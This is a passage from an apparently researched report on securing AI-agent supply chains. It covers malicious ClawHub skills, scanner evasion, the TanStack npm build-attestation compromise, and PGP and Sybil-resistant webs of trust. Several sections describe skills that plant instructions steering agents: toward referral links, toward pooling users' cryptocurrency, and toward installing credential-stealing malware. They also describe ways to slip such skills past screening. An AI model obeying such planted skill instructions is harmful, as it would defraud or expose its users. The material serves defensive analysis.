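| MCP Registry, domain | The domain's DNS or website | io.modelcontextprotocol/everything | A hijacked domain, or a stolen old key still in its DNS |
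| ARD | The domain's DNS or website | urn:air:example.com:tools:weather | A hijacked domain or website |

Tying entries to domains would make some impersonation harder, because an attacker who can type "Google" into a listing normally can't put a catalog on google.com. But attackers could still publish valid entries from a lookalike domain, and the hijackers who took over Ghana's .gh domain in September could have published under any .gh address. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* adds that controlling a domain proves neither legal authority nor a tool's safety.

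An ARD catalog can also carry a signature, which an agent checks against a key at the publisher's identity address. *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, from specification.website, warns that this check is circular if someone who can alter the catalog can also alter the key, the same weakness as a hash published beside its file.

ARD's larger effect would be to change who does the vetting. People currently install each component before using it. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes that language models instead find and call what they need as they work. No user would look at a listing first, so the search service or the agent would have to do all the checking. The proposal was at version 0.91 in August.

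### ClawHavoc

ClawHub grew quickly while it had little or no malware screening. According to Snyk, daily skill submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January 2026 to over 500 by early February. Around the start of February, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 of them (12%) were malicious, and that 335 of those apparently came from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

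The campaign exploited the habit of following installation instructions. Each skill's professional-looking documentation claimed that the skill needed another program to work. That program came from a different website and stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Windows version was in a password-protected archive, which automated antivirus scanners can't open. The malware was never in the skill's folder, so a registry that scanned the folder for known malware would have found only text.

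The attackers disguised their skills as tools that would appeal to people with something to steal or that many people would search for. Koi counted 111 disguised as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities and 29 with names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line program.

The other six malicious skills worked differently. Two were working search tools for a prediction market, with a back door hidden among hundreds of lines of ordinary code. The back door opened when the user ran a search, so a reviewer who read only the installation steps would have missed it. A user who tried the skill would have seen the search work. Another skill was disguised as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

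By February 16, ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones. That number had more than doubled in about two weeks, although the malicious share had fallen to just under 8%. The new finds included fake security scanners. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives a higher count of 1,184 for February 5 and traces all of those packages to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677.

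### Five skills that passed the screening

ClawHub responded to the February reports with two automatic checks, VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan. ClawScan uses a language model to read a skill's files and judge them. The April verdict on ClawHub's *Skill Publisher* (2026) lists the model as gpt-5-mini. ClawScan did not run the skills, according to an audit page that ClawHub (2026) published in May.

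Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that users could still download. After Unit 42 reported them, OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts.

Two of the five skills posed as assistants for TradingView, a site for market traders. They used the ClawHavoc method, including the fake requirement to install something first, but with new malware and a new server. One had received a Pass and the other had no verdict. These two cases reflect worst on the screening, because more than 300 skills had followed the same pattern in February and researchers had described it publicly. The checks evidently did not recognize a known attack when the attackers changed the malware and server.

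The third skill, omnicogg, carried ordinary ClawHavoc-style instructions in a text file, followed by 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip very large files, and VirusTotal reported this one as clean. *Anatomy of a Deception* (Cohen, 2026), a public report from JFrog, a well-known company that also sells software security products, had already exposed omnicogg by name on March 6. The skill was still available in mid-May, about ten weeks later.

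The last two skills used no malware. One, money-radar, offered to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any financial question, it had the agent download a list of about 60 products from the author's site, each with a referral link that credited the author. Its instructions were to always use those links. The author could edit the list at any time and so change what every user's agent recommended.

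The other, letssendit, led agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. The operator then bought a new token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. When the token went on public sale, outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme, but doesn't say how many agents took part or how much anyone lost.

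These two cases are difficult for a scanner because the harm depends on where the money goes, which the files only partly show. Money-radar recommended financial products, as advertised, and had an obvious reason to go online for product data. A reviewer would have to ask whether the advice served the user or the author to see the problem. ClawHub could partly solve this without a better scanner by requiring authors to disclose commissions to users. A model could then look for undisclosed ones, since the instruction to use referral links was in plain text. Letssendit is harder to address because the operator's early purchases happened outside the skill. Verifying the authors' identities would not have prevented either scheme, though it might have made the authors easier to pursue.

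Unit 42 does not report how many skills it examined, so the five it found don't give a failure rate. Palo Alto Networks lists Koi's security product among its own. The best-known investigations of ClawHub therefore come from businesses that share an interest in selling protection against what they found. The individual cases are still convincing, because Unit 42 published the file hashes and the verdicts the skills had received.

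### What ClawHub does now

On June 1 ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills, and it now runs NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, on them. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* also lists a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent and ClawScan's own analysis. An earlier version included VirusTotal, but the current one doesn't list it. If ClawHub has stopped using VirusTotal altogether, that may be a loss, since VirusTotal did well on the real attacks in the benchmark by Guo and colleagues.

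ClawHub now hides every release until it passes review, a change that probably matters more than the choice of scanners. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Publishing* stated only that a new release "may" stay out of normal installation until the review finished. Now, if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, ClawHub does not publish the release. Under this rule, the TradingView skill that had no verdict should not have appeared.

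ClawHub applies the same principle to compiled Python code. It rejects any skill that contains such code, because Tencent's scanner can't yet inspect it. A similar rule for files too large to scan would have stopped omnicogg. The rule would rarely affect honest authors, because a skill rarely needs a 22-megabyte text file.

Each listing shows the result of the audit as a status.

| Status | What it means |
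|---|---|
| Pass | The audit found no visible issue above low risk |
| Review | Users should read the findings first, though the release may be legitimate |
| Warn | The audit found a high-impact concern or warning sign |
| Malicious | Users should not install it |

A separate risk level estimates how much damage the release could do with the access it requests. A skill that posts to a user's account might get "Review" and a "Medium" risk level even if no one suspects its author.

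An agent could easily take a Pass as stronger evidence of safety than it is. The audit mainly checks whether a release does what users would expect from its description, and money-radar shows how a harmful skill can meet that test. ClawHub also leaves low-confidence findings out of the public summary, so a release can show a Pass even when a scanner has flagged a possible problem. OpenClaw itself warns that an audit does not guarantee safety.

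OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes how ClawHub handles skills that turn out to be bad after publication. Signed-in users can report a listing, and ClawHub can hide it, block it or ban the publisher. An automatic daily check looks for accounts with signs of abuse. It can warn the publisher and then ban the account if the signs persist past a deadline, and publishers can appeal. These measures don't affect copies that users have already installed.

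### Making skills pass an exam

ClawHub's audits look for signs of danger. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) propose that registries also require evidence that a skill is beneficial. Their registry would have an agent attempt each of a series of tasks with and without the skill, and would admit the skill only if it clearly raised the agent's score.

The statistics have to cope with a registry that checks the results as they arrive and would like to stop early. An ordinary significance test fails here. When the researchers simulated repeating one after every task, it admitted up to 34.5% of useless skills, against an intended 5%. They use a betting test instead. Let D be the score with the skill minus the score without it, so on a pass/fail task D is 1, 0 or −1. The registry starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and after each task multiplies it by

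1 + λD/2,

where λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 1, the stake grows by half when the agent passes only with the skill, halves when it passes only without it, and stays the same after a tie. The registry admits the skill if the stake reaches 20. A useless skill can't make the stake grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the exam lasts.

Eight straight wins would be enough at this bet size, since 1.5^8 is about 25.6. Most skills fall far short of this because ties are so common. In two public benchmarks, SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench, 54% and 69% of the comparisons were ties.

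As a result, a registry could certify very few skills this way from the existing evidence. SkillsBench has 18 comparisons for each of 87 skills. A registry that considered the skills one at a time, and limited false admissions across its whole collection, would admit an average of 2.4 of them. SWE-Skills-Bench has only 10 comparisons for each skill on each combination of agent and model, and with that many the test admitted no skills. Skills that the test doesn't admit may still be useful. A conventional analysis of the complete SkillsBench data certified 21, and skills chosen in that way from half of the data nearly always helped in the other half too. Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that a typical helpful skill would need 56 comparisons to be admitted, or 135 if the registry also limited false admissions across its collection.

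Collecting that many can be cheap. In trials with two current models, the researchers generated fresh tasks automatically and spent under $10 on each study. Three skills published by other people passed the exam, while three published math skills failed it, all of which lowered the models' scores. But the exam works only for tasks that a program can generate and grade, so it suits a skill for formatting references much better than one for managing a person's inbox.

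The scheme also depends on knowing who submitted a skill. An author who resubmitted a useless skill 20 times would get it past an ordinary version of the exam 42.4% of the time. Raising the standard with each attempt cuts this to 2.4%, but only if the registry can tell that the attempts come from the same author. Someone could avoid the higher standard by opening a new account for each attempt, which is a form of Sybil attack. Chettupalli and Dingari say that preventing this would require verified identities or a deposit that the author could lose.

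Passing the exam is not evidence of safety, as the researchers point out. The prediction-market tools with the back door might well have passed, because they worked as advertised. Money-radar might have passed too, since an exam that graded financial answers would probably not check whose referral link they contained.

Testing for harm in the same way would need many more runs. If an agent used a skill 299 times without incident, a registry could conclude with 95% confidence only that the skill misbehaves in fewer than 1% of similar sessions. An attacker could also write the skill to behave well until a later date.

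### Did the screening help?

Several companies have counted malicious skills, but their counts don't show whether ClawHub became safer. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports 969 malicious skills across ClawHub and skills.sh, after JFrog's researchers removed many false positives. JFrog (2026) announced the figure on May 20.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | Skills examined |
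|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Early February | 341 | 2,857 on ClawHub |
| Koi | February 16 | 824 | More than 10,700 on ClawHub |
| Unit 42 | February to May | 5 that ClawHub had not blocked | Not stated |
| JFrog | May 20 | 969 | Skills on ClawHub and skills.sh |

JFrog's count of 969 malicious skills is only slightly higher than Koi's in February, although it covers a second registry. This could mean that few new malicious skills had appeared, or that JFrog applied a stricter standard. The comparison also depends on whether JFrog counted skills that the registries had already removed. In March the two registries listed roughly 120,000 skills. If JFrog examined about that many, 969 would be 0.8%, far below Koi's 12%. But many skills on skills.sh come from ordinary software projects, so adding that registry would lower the rate even if ClawHub had not improved.

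What one would like to know is the share of malicious submissions that ClawHub catches:

catch rate = blocked / (blocked + missed).

Outsiders can't fully observe how many malicious skills ClawHub's screening catches or misses. Unit 42's five skills are a minimum for the number missed. If only those five got through, the screening would have caught 99% of malicious skills had attackers submitted 500, but only half had they submitted ten. Hiding releases until they pass protects users, but it also prevents researchers from seeing the ones ClawHub blocks. Before that rule, researchers could download everything and count the malicious skills themselves.

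The screening probably helped against crude attacks. In February a single campaign had 335 skills listed at once, and Unit 42 reports nothing on that scale among the skills that later got through. But attackers still got skills past the screening by changing their server, padding a file or leaving out malware. Nobody has yet shown how much difference the stricter rules and additional scanners have made since June.

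OpenClaw has released ClawScan as a program that anyone can run, so researchers can test part of the system. The program includes a command for trying different scanners on benchmark collections of skills. Attackers can also use it to revise a skill until it passes. The scanner's score would not measure how quickly ClawHub's staff act on reports, which was part of what went wrong with omnicogg.

ClawHub could settle much of this itself. It could publish monthly figures on how many releases it blocks and how long removals take after a report. It could also let outside researchers submit harmless imitations of known attacks and report how many got through. Until a registry does something like this, an agent has no good estimate of how much a Pass lowers the risk that a skill is malicious.

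## Does a signed build record show that a component is safe?

A build attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a file. It is evidence of how a component was made, whereas a Pass on ClawHub is a judgment about the component's contents. Someone who reviews only the source can miss changes an attacker makes after the component leaves its source repository, and a build attestation makes those changes easier to catch. However, in May 2026 an attacker published malware with valid attestations under the name of TanStack, a widely used family of JavaScript libraries.

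### How a build record is made

Many open-source projects have a hosted service, such as GitHub Actions, build and publish their releases. The service follows a workflow, a script stored in the project's repository. For a package on npm, the record comes about in four steps:

1. GitHub gives the running workflow a signed identity token that lists its repository and workflow file.
2. The workflow presents the token to Sigstore, the free signing service, which issues a certificate that lasts only minutes.
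3. The workflow signs a statement that lists the source repository, the workflow and the hash of the finished package.
4. The signed statement goes into a public log.

An agent can check the signature and compare the package's hash with the one in the statement. Each release uses a new key, so the project has no long-lived signing key for a thief to steal.

In July 2025, npm introduced trusted publishing, which uses the same kind of identity token to control who may publish. A maintainer registers a repository and workflow with npm, and npm gives that workflow a short-lived credential for each release. According to npm's documentation, publishing this way also creates a build record automatically if the repository and the package are both public.

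SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades build records by how much they guarantee. Level 1 requires only that a record exists. Level 2 also requires that a hosted service runs the build and that the record is authenticated. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one can't tamper with another and none can access the signing key. The SLSA project puts npm's records at Level 2.

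### Attacks that a record exposes

If someone swaps a file after the build, its hash no longer matches the one in the record. An impostor can't produce a valid record from the real project's repository unless they can run code there. A user still has to know which repository is real, so a record would not have helped the Go developers who mistook boltdb-go/bolt for boltdb/bolt.

Trusted publishing mainly defends against stolen passwords and tokens. In March 2026, attackers took over the account of a maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript package with more than 100 million downloads a week. They published an update that added a malicious dependency but changed none of Axios's source code, as a16z's *Et Tu, Agent?* describes. A maintainer who publishes only through a workflow has no publishing token on their laptop for an attacker to steal.

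Trusted publishing blocks stolen tokens only if the maintainer also turns off token publishing. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) said that npm would "only accept publishes from the specific workflow you've authorized". But the current documentation describes trusted publishing as an addition to tokens and manual publishing, and advises maintainers to turn tokens off separately. Until they do, a thief with a token can still publish, though without a record from the project's own workflow.

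### The TanStack compromise

On May 11, 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. The attacker had submitted a proposed change whose code left altered files in storage. The genuine release workflow later reused those files, which let the attacker publish with that workflow's identity. This account comes from a postmortem that Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote the same day, copied in traeai's *Postmortem*.

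Npm accepted the packages without a stolen token because they came from the workflow that TanStack had registered. Their records listed the correct repository, workflow and branch, and no signature check could have distinguished them from TanStack's real releases.

Anyone who installed one of these versions ran malware that collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm. If the victim maintained other packages, the malware republished those with a copy of itself. It spread to more than 170 packages, according to the SLSA project. The attack led to a ransom incident at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intrusion was limited to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

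heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack admitted it had been too careless, since GitHub had warned about this kind of workflow for years.

### Did the signal fail?

Critics see attacks like this as a failure of the trust signal. In *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, Proulx (2026) argues this about an attack three weeks later, in which more than 30 Red Hat packages shipped malware. "Every supply-chain trust control passed," Proulx writes, because npm accepted a workflow with the right filename from any branch. The build records listed the temporary branch the attacker had used, but nobody checked it.

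After the TanStack attack, the SLSA project said that the packages' build records were accurate. They correctly identified where the build ran, but a Level 2 record doesn't guarantee that nobody interfered with the build. Some reports had described the packages as having Level 3 records, which offer a stronger guarantee than npm provides. The project argues that a Level 3 build service would have stopped the attack by preventing the altered files from passing from one build to another.

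The project is right about what the standard promises, but npm told users something broader. Its documentation calls the records "cryptographic proof of where and how your package was built". TanStack's records were correct about where the packages were built but misleading about how, because the workflow's own publishing step never ran and the malware sent the packages to npm directly. The documentation also still says the identity tokens "cannot be extracted or reused", although the attacker extracted one. A user who relied on that page had good reason to think this attack was impossible.

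Level 3 would not have protected Red Hat, because the attacker's workflow was in the branch that the record listed. Isolation protects a build from outside interference, but it can't make hostile source code safe. On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow, so users also have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

### Detection and clean-up

An outside researcher recognized a malicious dependency in the TanStack packages and reported it publicly at about 19:50, half an hour after the first release. The signed build records had not alerted anyone to the attack, and TanStack had no alerts of its own.

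GitHub's data showed that both workflow runs had failed, because the malware broke the project's tests, yet each had published packages. The SLSA project suggests that an alert for this mismatch could have shortened users' exposure by hours. That seems optimistic, since the public report came after only half an hour and much of the later delay was in removing the packages. Npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff.

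Npm could hold each release until its workflow run finishes successfully. According to the times in the postmortem, the two runs failed eight and six seconds after the malicious releases, so a hold of a few seconds would have blocked them. It would not stop an attacker who avoided breaking the tests, and Linsley considers it lucky that the tests broke in this case.

The records were not much help in finding the bad versions either, because good and bad releases had the same origin. TanStack had to scan all 295 of its packages to find the 42 affected ones. Trusted publishing helped contain the attack, since the stolen credentials expired quickly. Once TanStack had deleted the altered files and fixed the workflow, the attacker had no TanStack token for publishing again.

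GitHub has since made this kind of attack harder. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes changes that now limit how less trusted workflows can alter shared storage. Maintainers can also let a workflow submit releases but not publish them. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a person then has to approve each release with a second login factor, and can do so only after a malware scan. This approval step would probably have stopped the TanStack releases, because nobody on the team was expecting 84 new versions. But it is optional, and InfoQ (2026) describes its adoption as uneven.

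Malware with valid build records has kept appearing. *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Socket, 2026) reports ten malicious versions of one package in August, all with valid records. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised package in September.

### A repository name that anyone could claim

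Trusted publishing also had a flaw. When a maintainer registered a repository, npm stored its name but not its permanent GitHub ID. An outsider who took over an abandoned name (repository hijacking) could therefore publish new versions of the package.

The security company Bloom Security reported the flaw to GitHub on June 6, 2026, and the details became public on October 13. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom tested the whole attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 others at risk. Those packages together had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

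The flaw affected only packages whose registered repository had never published a version, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). After a first release, npm relied on the permanent number, so only maintainers who had set up trusted publishing but never used it were exposed.

GitHub had good reason to know about the risk. In a public discussion on GitHub, a maintainer had asked for trusted publishing to use the permanent number. In April, GitHub (2026) warned that new owners of recycled names could gain access to other people's cloud services. It also announced that it would add permanent numbers to the part of the identity token that those services check.

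GitHub announced a fix on October 2. According to npm's documentation, a maintainer now has two days to publish a first release from a newly registered repository, or the registration expires. The first release ties the registration to the repository's "immutable identity".

A release made through this flaw would have carried a valid record that identified the attacker's repository. People are less likely to notice such a release when agents install it. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) cites Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and up to about 350 on a developer's. The figures come from customers of Bloom, which sells security products, so they may not be typical of other companies.

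### What an agent can infer

A valid record shows where a package came from, but the agent still has to decide whether that is the right source. To do this, the agent should compare the repository, workflow and branch with those of earlier releases.

| Case | What the record listed | Would that comparison have raised a concern? |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | The usual repository, workflow and branch | No |
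| Red Hat | A temporary branch | Yes, if the agent checked the branch |
| npm naming flaw | A repository that had never published the package | Yes, but an honest move to a new repository looks the same |

An agent should refuse a package if its build record is invalid. A failed signature check or a mismatched hash may mean only that the download went wrong, but the agent loses little by trying again or keeping its old version.

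A missing build record is, by itself, weak evidence that a component is unsafe. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* found that about half of the 27 most-downloaded npm packages did not use trusted publishing. Projects that build from private repositories can't get a record from npm, and some maintainers deliberately avoid automated publishing. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, has described publishing from a maintainer's own computer with a strong login as the most secure option for many projects.

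A missing build record is much more suspicious if the package has always had one before. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 0.1% of updates are malicious. If 50% of honest updates and 90% of malicious ones across all packages have no record, a missing record raises the chance that an update is malicious only to about 0.18%. For packages that have always had records, suppose that 1% of honest updates and 50% of malicious ones have none. A missing record then raises the chance 50-fold, to almost 5%, while a valid one only halves it, to about 0.05%. An agent should therefore remember which packages normally have records, because otherwise an attacker who can't forge a record can leave it out without raising much suspicion.

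It is unclear whether any skill registry requires a build record. A requirement would help most with tool servers and plugins that ship compiled code, because users can't easily compare that code with its source. A skill made of text files needs no build, and a registry can compare the folder directly with the repository it came from. On npm, a public GitHub repository is enough to produce a record, so both newcomers without a reputation and attackers with new accounts could meet the requirement.

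## How does a web of trust work, and why has it stayed small?

A build record can tie a component to an account, but the account may belong to a stranger. In a web of trust, people vouch for one another's keys, and each user decides whose word to accept. PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an encryption program from 1991, made the idea well known. GnuPG, a free program that follows the same standard, still supports it.

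### Two separate judgments

Any PGP user can sign another person's public key to show that they believe it belongs to the person named on it. Before relying on a signature by someone called Ben, a user has to judge whether the key that made it really belongs to Ben, and whether Ben checks identities carefully enough for his signatures to count. If Ben is an old friend who signs any key he is given, the user can be sure of the first and doubtful about the second.

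GnuPG calculates the first judgment, called validity, from the signatures it has. The user makes the second by choosing one of four levels described in *The GNU Privacy Handbook*: unknown, none, marginal or full. Full trust in Ben means that his signature on a key counts as much as the user's own. The levels stay on the user's computer, so Ben doesn't see how he was rated.

By default, GnuPG treats a key as valid if it meets two conditions:

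1. The user has signed it, or one fully trusted person has, or three marginally trusted people have.
2. The chain of signatures from the user to the key has at most five steps.

Only signatures from keys that are themselves valid count. GnuPG's *How to change the configuration* still lists the same numbers as defaults.

Suppose Ana wants to check a skill that Gus has signed. She has met Ben, Carla and Dev and signed their keys. All three have signed Erin's key. Ben has also signed Femi's, and Erin has signed Gus's.

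| Whom Ana trusts to vouch for others | Erin's key | Femi's key | Gus's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, Carla and Dev marginally | Valid | Not valid | Not valid |
| The same, and Erin fully | Valid | Not valid | Valid |
| Only Ben, fully | Valid | Valid | Not valid |

In the first row, Erin's key has the three signatures it needs and Femi's has only one. Gus's key fails even though Erin's is valid, because Ana has not yet decided whether Erin is a careful signer. Once she trusts Erin fully, the chain from Ana through Ben and Erin to Gus has three steps, and GnuPG accepts it.

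Ana then knows only that the skill came from Gus, since Erin vouched for his name and not for his honesty.

Three signatures help only if the signers make their mistakes independently. If each signer accepts a false identity 20% of the time, an impostor would fool three independent signers 0.8% of the time. If all three looked at the same forged passport at the same event, the figure could be close to 20%. Long chains also add risk. In a five-step chain, four other people supply the signatures. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%.

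### Why open voting fails

Setting trust levels by hand is a lot of work, but letting every accepted member vouch for newcomers gives an attacker unlimited identities, as Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). If a system accepts anyone for whom three members vouch, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to admit as many more as they like. Requiring ten members to vouch only means that the attacker must first get ten identities accepted.

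The system could make identities harder to create, for instance by having each newcomer's computer solve a hard puzzle. But an attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve 1,000 puzzles at once. If newcomers solve their puzzles at different times, one computer can also create many identities in turn. Douceur concluded that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic conditions such as everyone having nearly equal resources and solving the puzzles at the same time.

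The central authority may be easy to overlook. ClawHub, for example, requires a GitHub account of a certain age, so it relies on GitHub to tell people apart, although GitHub does not check that each account belongs to a different person.

Douceur counts PGP's web among the vulnerable systems, but the web is less exposed than open voting. An attacker with three valid keys can't vouch for anyone to Ana until she decides to trust the keys' owners as signers. This manual work protects her, but it also puts most people off.

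In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) examined which automatic rules could replace that work. They proved that no useful rule can resist false identities if it treats everyone alike and considers only who vouches for whom. An attacker can copy the whole network with false accounts. The copy of the most trusted member then has the same position as the original, so the rule must give both the same score.

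A rule can resist this if it measures trust outward from a particular person or group, because the attacker can't copy the starting point. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman also treats personalized scores as necessary. A registry that shows every user the same score, based only on other users' votes, does not meet this requirement.

### Limiting the damage with flow

Levien and Aiken (1998) had already described a resistant rule in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*. Under their rule, trust flows through a network from a trusted starting point, and only a limited amount can pass through each member. Levien later used the idea on Advogato, a community blog for free software developers. Users there certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and trust flowed from four chosen users, according to C2 Wiki's *Advogato Trust Metric*.

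Each account has a capacity, and accounts closer to the starting point have larger capacities. An accepted account uses one unit of trust and can pass the rest to the accounts it certifies. Suppose the starting account has a capacity of 9, accounts one step away have 4, and accounts two steps away have 3. The starting account certifies Ana and Ben. Ana certifies three honest people. Ben certifies Femi and, by mistake, an attacker, who certifies 1,000 false accounts.

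The starting account keeps one unit and sends four each to Ana and Ben. Ana keeps one and passes one to each of her three acquaintances. Ben also keeps one, which leaves three. If Femi gets one of those, the attacker gets two, enough to admit the attacker's own account and one fake account. At worst, Femi gets nothing and three of the attacker's accounts get in. Creating a million accounts would not help, because all the attacker's units have to come through Ben. Under open voting with a single voucher, all 1,001 accounts would get in.

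In general,

attacker's accounts accepted ≤ Σ (c_x − 1),

where the sum runs over the honest users x who certify any of the attacker's accounts, and c_x is the capacity of each. For Ben this is 4 − 1 = 3. If Ana made the same mistake, the limit would be 6.

The attacker therefore gains most by fooling people near the starting point. *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* further objects that if the attacker can also influence which other users the fooled users certify, the fooled users' capacities can rise, and the attacker's gain grows with the square of the effort. Matt Brubeck replied there that the proof holds as long as the attacker can only persuade fooled users to certify false accounts. Real attackers may well be able to influence other certifications too.

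The limit applies to honest people too. If Ben introduced five honest newcomers whom nobody else knew, only three could get in. A new community that knows the rest of the network only through Ben has the same pattern of connections as a cluster of false accounts, so raising his capacity would admit more of either.

*Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics*, Levien's later account of running Advogato, reports that the rule worked but that the site had to match the rule's assumptions. That is encouraging, though it is the designer's own assessment. The stakes are also higher for a skill registry, where a successful attacker may gain thousands of users' passwords rather than standing on a blog.

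### How far PGP's web reached

*Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) measured the real network using a December 2009 copy of the public key servers, which store keys and the signatures on them so that people can find both.

| Group | Keys |
|---|---|
| All keys on the servers | 2,725,504 |
| Valid keys that had signed another key or carried a signature from one | 325,410 |
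| Largest group in which a chain led from every key to every other | 44,952 |

Fewer than 2% of the keys were in the largest group, and only their owners could use the web fully. Even within that group, GnuPG's five-step limit meant that the best-placed key could reach only about 40,100 others, and three quarters of the keys could reach no more than about 30,500. Most keys in the group had only one or two signatures from others, so they could not meet the three-signature rule and depended on a user fully trusting one signer.

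These figures are also a best case, because trust levels are private and the researchers had to assume that every signer was trustworthy. About two thirds of the signatures in the group came with no claim about how carefully the signer had checked. But the servers never deleted anything, so the total includes more than 500,000 expired or revoked keys and surely many that their owners had abandoned. Some active users may never have uploaded their keys.

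The web was hard to break up, since the researchers had to remove about 14,000 randomly chosen keys to cut the largest group in half. Its problem was that few people joined. Werner Koch, GnuPG's main author, gave some reasons in a 2017 talk, according to an article that a reader quoted under LWN's *OpenPGP certificate flooding* (2019). Koch thought only "geeks" could understand the web of trust, and not all of them. He said it also exposed people's social lives, since a signature suggests that two people met on a certain date. He preferred trust on first use for most people.

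### Junk signatures on the key servers

The key servers accepted any signature on any key, even one from a stranger. In mid-2019 somebody used this to flood the keys of two well-known PGP developers, dkg and Robert J. Hansen, with worthless signatures. In *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, dkg counted about 55,000 on one key, which had grown to 17 megabytes. Hansen had nearly 150,000, according to Neal (2019).

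The junk signatures made real keys unusable, though they did not make anyone trust a false one. GnuPG usually failed to import dkg's key from the servers. On a computer that already had the key, checking one signed software release took 145 seconds of processor time, compared with less than a second normally. Better software could handle the junk, since Neal imported Hansen's key in 5.1 seconds with a newer program called Sequoia. But every GnuPG user was exposed, and the servers could not easily remove the junk because they constantly copied signatures from one another.

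Developers had known about the weakness for years, and someone had put about 5,000 junk signatures on Koch's own key more than a year earlier. A flow-based rule would not have helped, because the software failed while processing the data, before it evaluated trust.

The repairs removed much of what the web needed. A new key server hands out keys without other people's signatures, and GnuPG version 2.2.17 began ignoring all such signatures from key servers by default. Koch acknowledged in his note on the change, copied in Arch Linux's *Commit in gnupg/trunk (PKGBUILD self-sigs-only.patch)*, that this made the servers unusable for obtaining keys for the web of trust. Users could still exchange signatures directly or restore the old behavior. The developers of Arch Linux, a version of Linux, proposed restoring the old behavior for their package installer, which sometimes had to verify a new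 packager's key. Schwartz (2019) explains in *pacman-key* that the installer "needs the WoT" (web of trust).

### PGP signatures on Python packages

PyPI, the Python registry, used to let publishers upload a PGP signature with each file. In May 2023 William Woodruff, an outside security engineer, checked whether anyone could use these signatures. Stufft (2023), in *Removing PGP from PyPI*, reports that 1,069 keys had produced about 50,000 signatures in three years. About 30% of the keys were not on any major public key server. Nearly half of the rest had another fault, such as being expired or having no valid link to a name.

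Only 36% of the keys, or about 385, could support a meaningful check. Even if those keys had made all 50,000 signatures, the signatures would have covered just 0.3% of the files uploaded in that period. PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures that month. It now ignores any that publishers upload, without showing an error message.

The audit did not measure how many users checked signatures. Some may have got a publisher's key from the project's own website, without needing a key server. The flooding had also damaged the key servers by early in the audit period, which may explain some of the missing keys. But few publishers had signed even before the flooding. A participant in the forum discussion *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* had found signatures on only 4% of uploads in 2016, so an agent that required a signature would have had to reject nearly all of them.

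Python's developers have since discussed dropping PGP in favor of Sigstore for releases of the language itself. LWN notes that Sigstore replaces the web of trust with central authorities that verify signers, and makes users dependent on a handful of providers.

### Debian's bounded web

Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers produce, has made a web of trust work for decades. It needs one because each full member can, without supervision, upload software that ends up on millions of computers. The members live all over the world and have no common employer to check who they are.

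A newcomer to Debian starts by sending in fixes, and for a while an existing member uploads the newcomer's work. Debian also requires at least two members' signatures on the newcomer's key, or endorsements from several members. A small team then adds the key to an official list, or keyring. Wolf and González Quiroga (2018), in *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust*, counted about 1,500 keys in Debian's active keyrings, when the public key servers held over 4 million.

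Members sign keys mostly at conferences, where they used to line up and check each other's identity papers. At the 2006 conference, a well-known member presented an official-looking document from an invented country, the "Transnational Republic", which led to a long argument about how carefully people were checking. With more than 150 participants, each could assume that the others had looked properly, so a key could collect many signatures without anyone having checked the owner's papers carefully.

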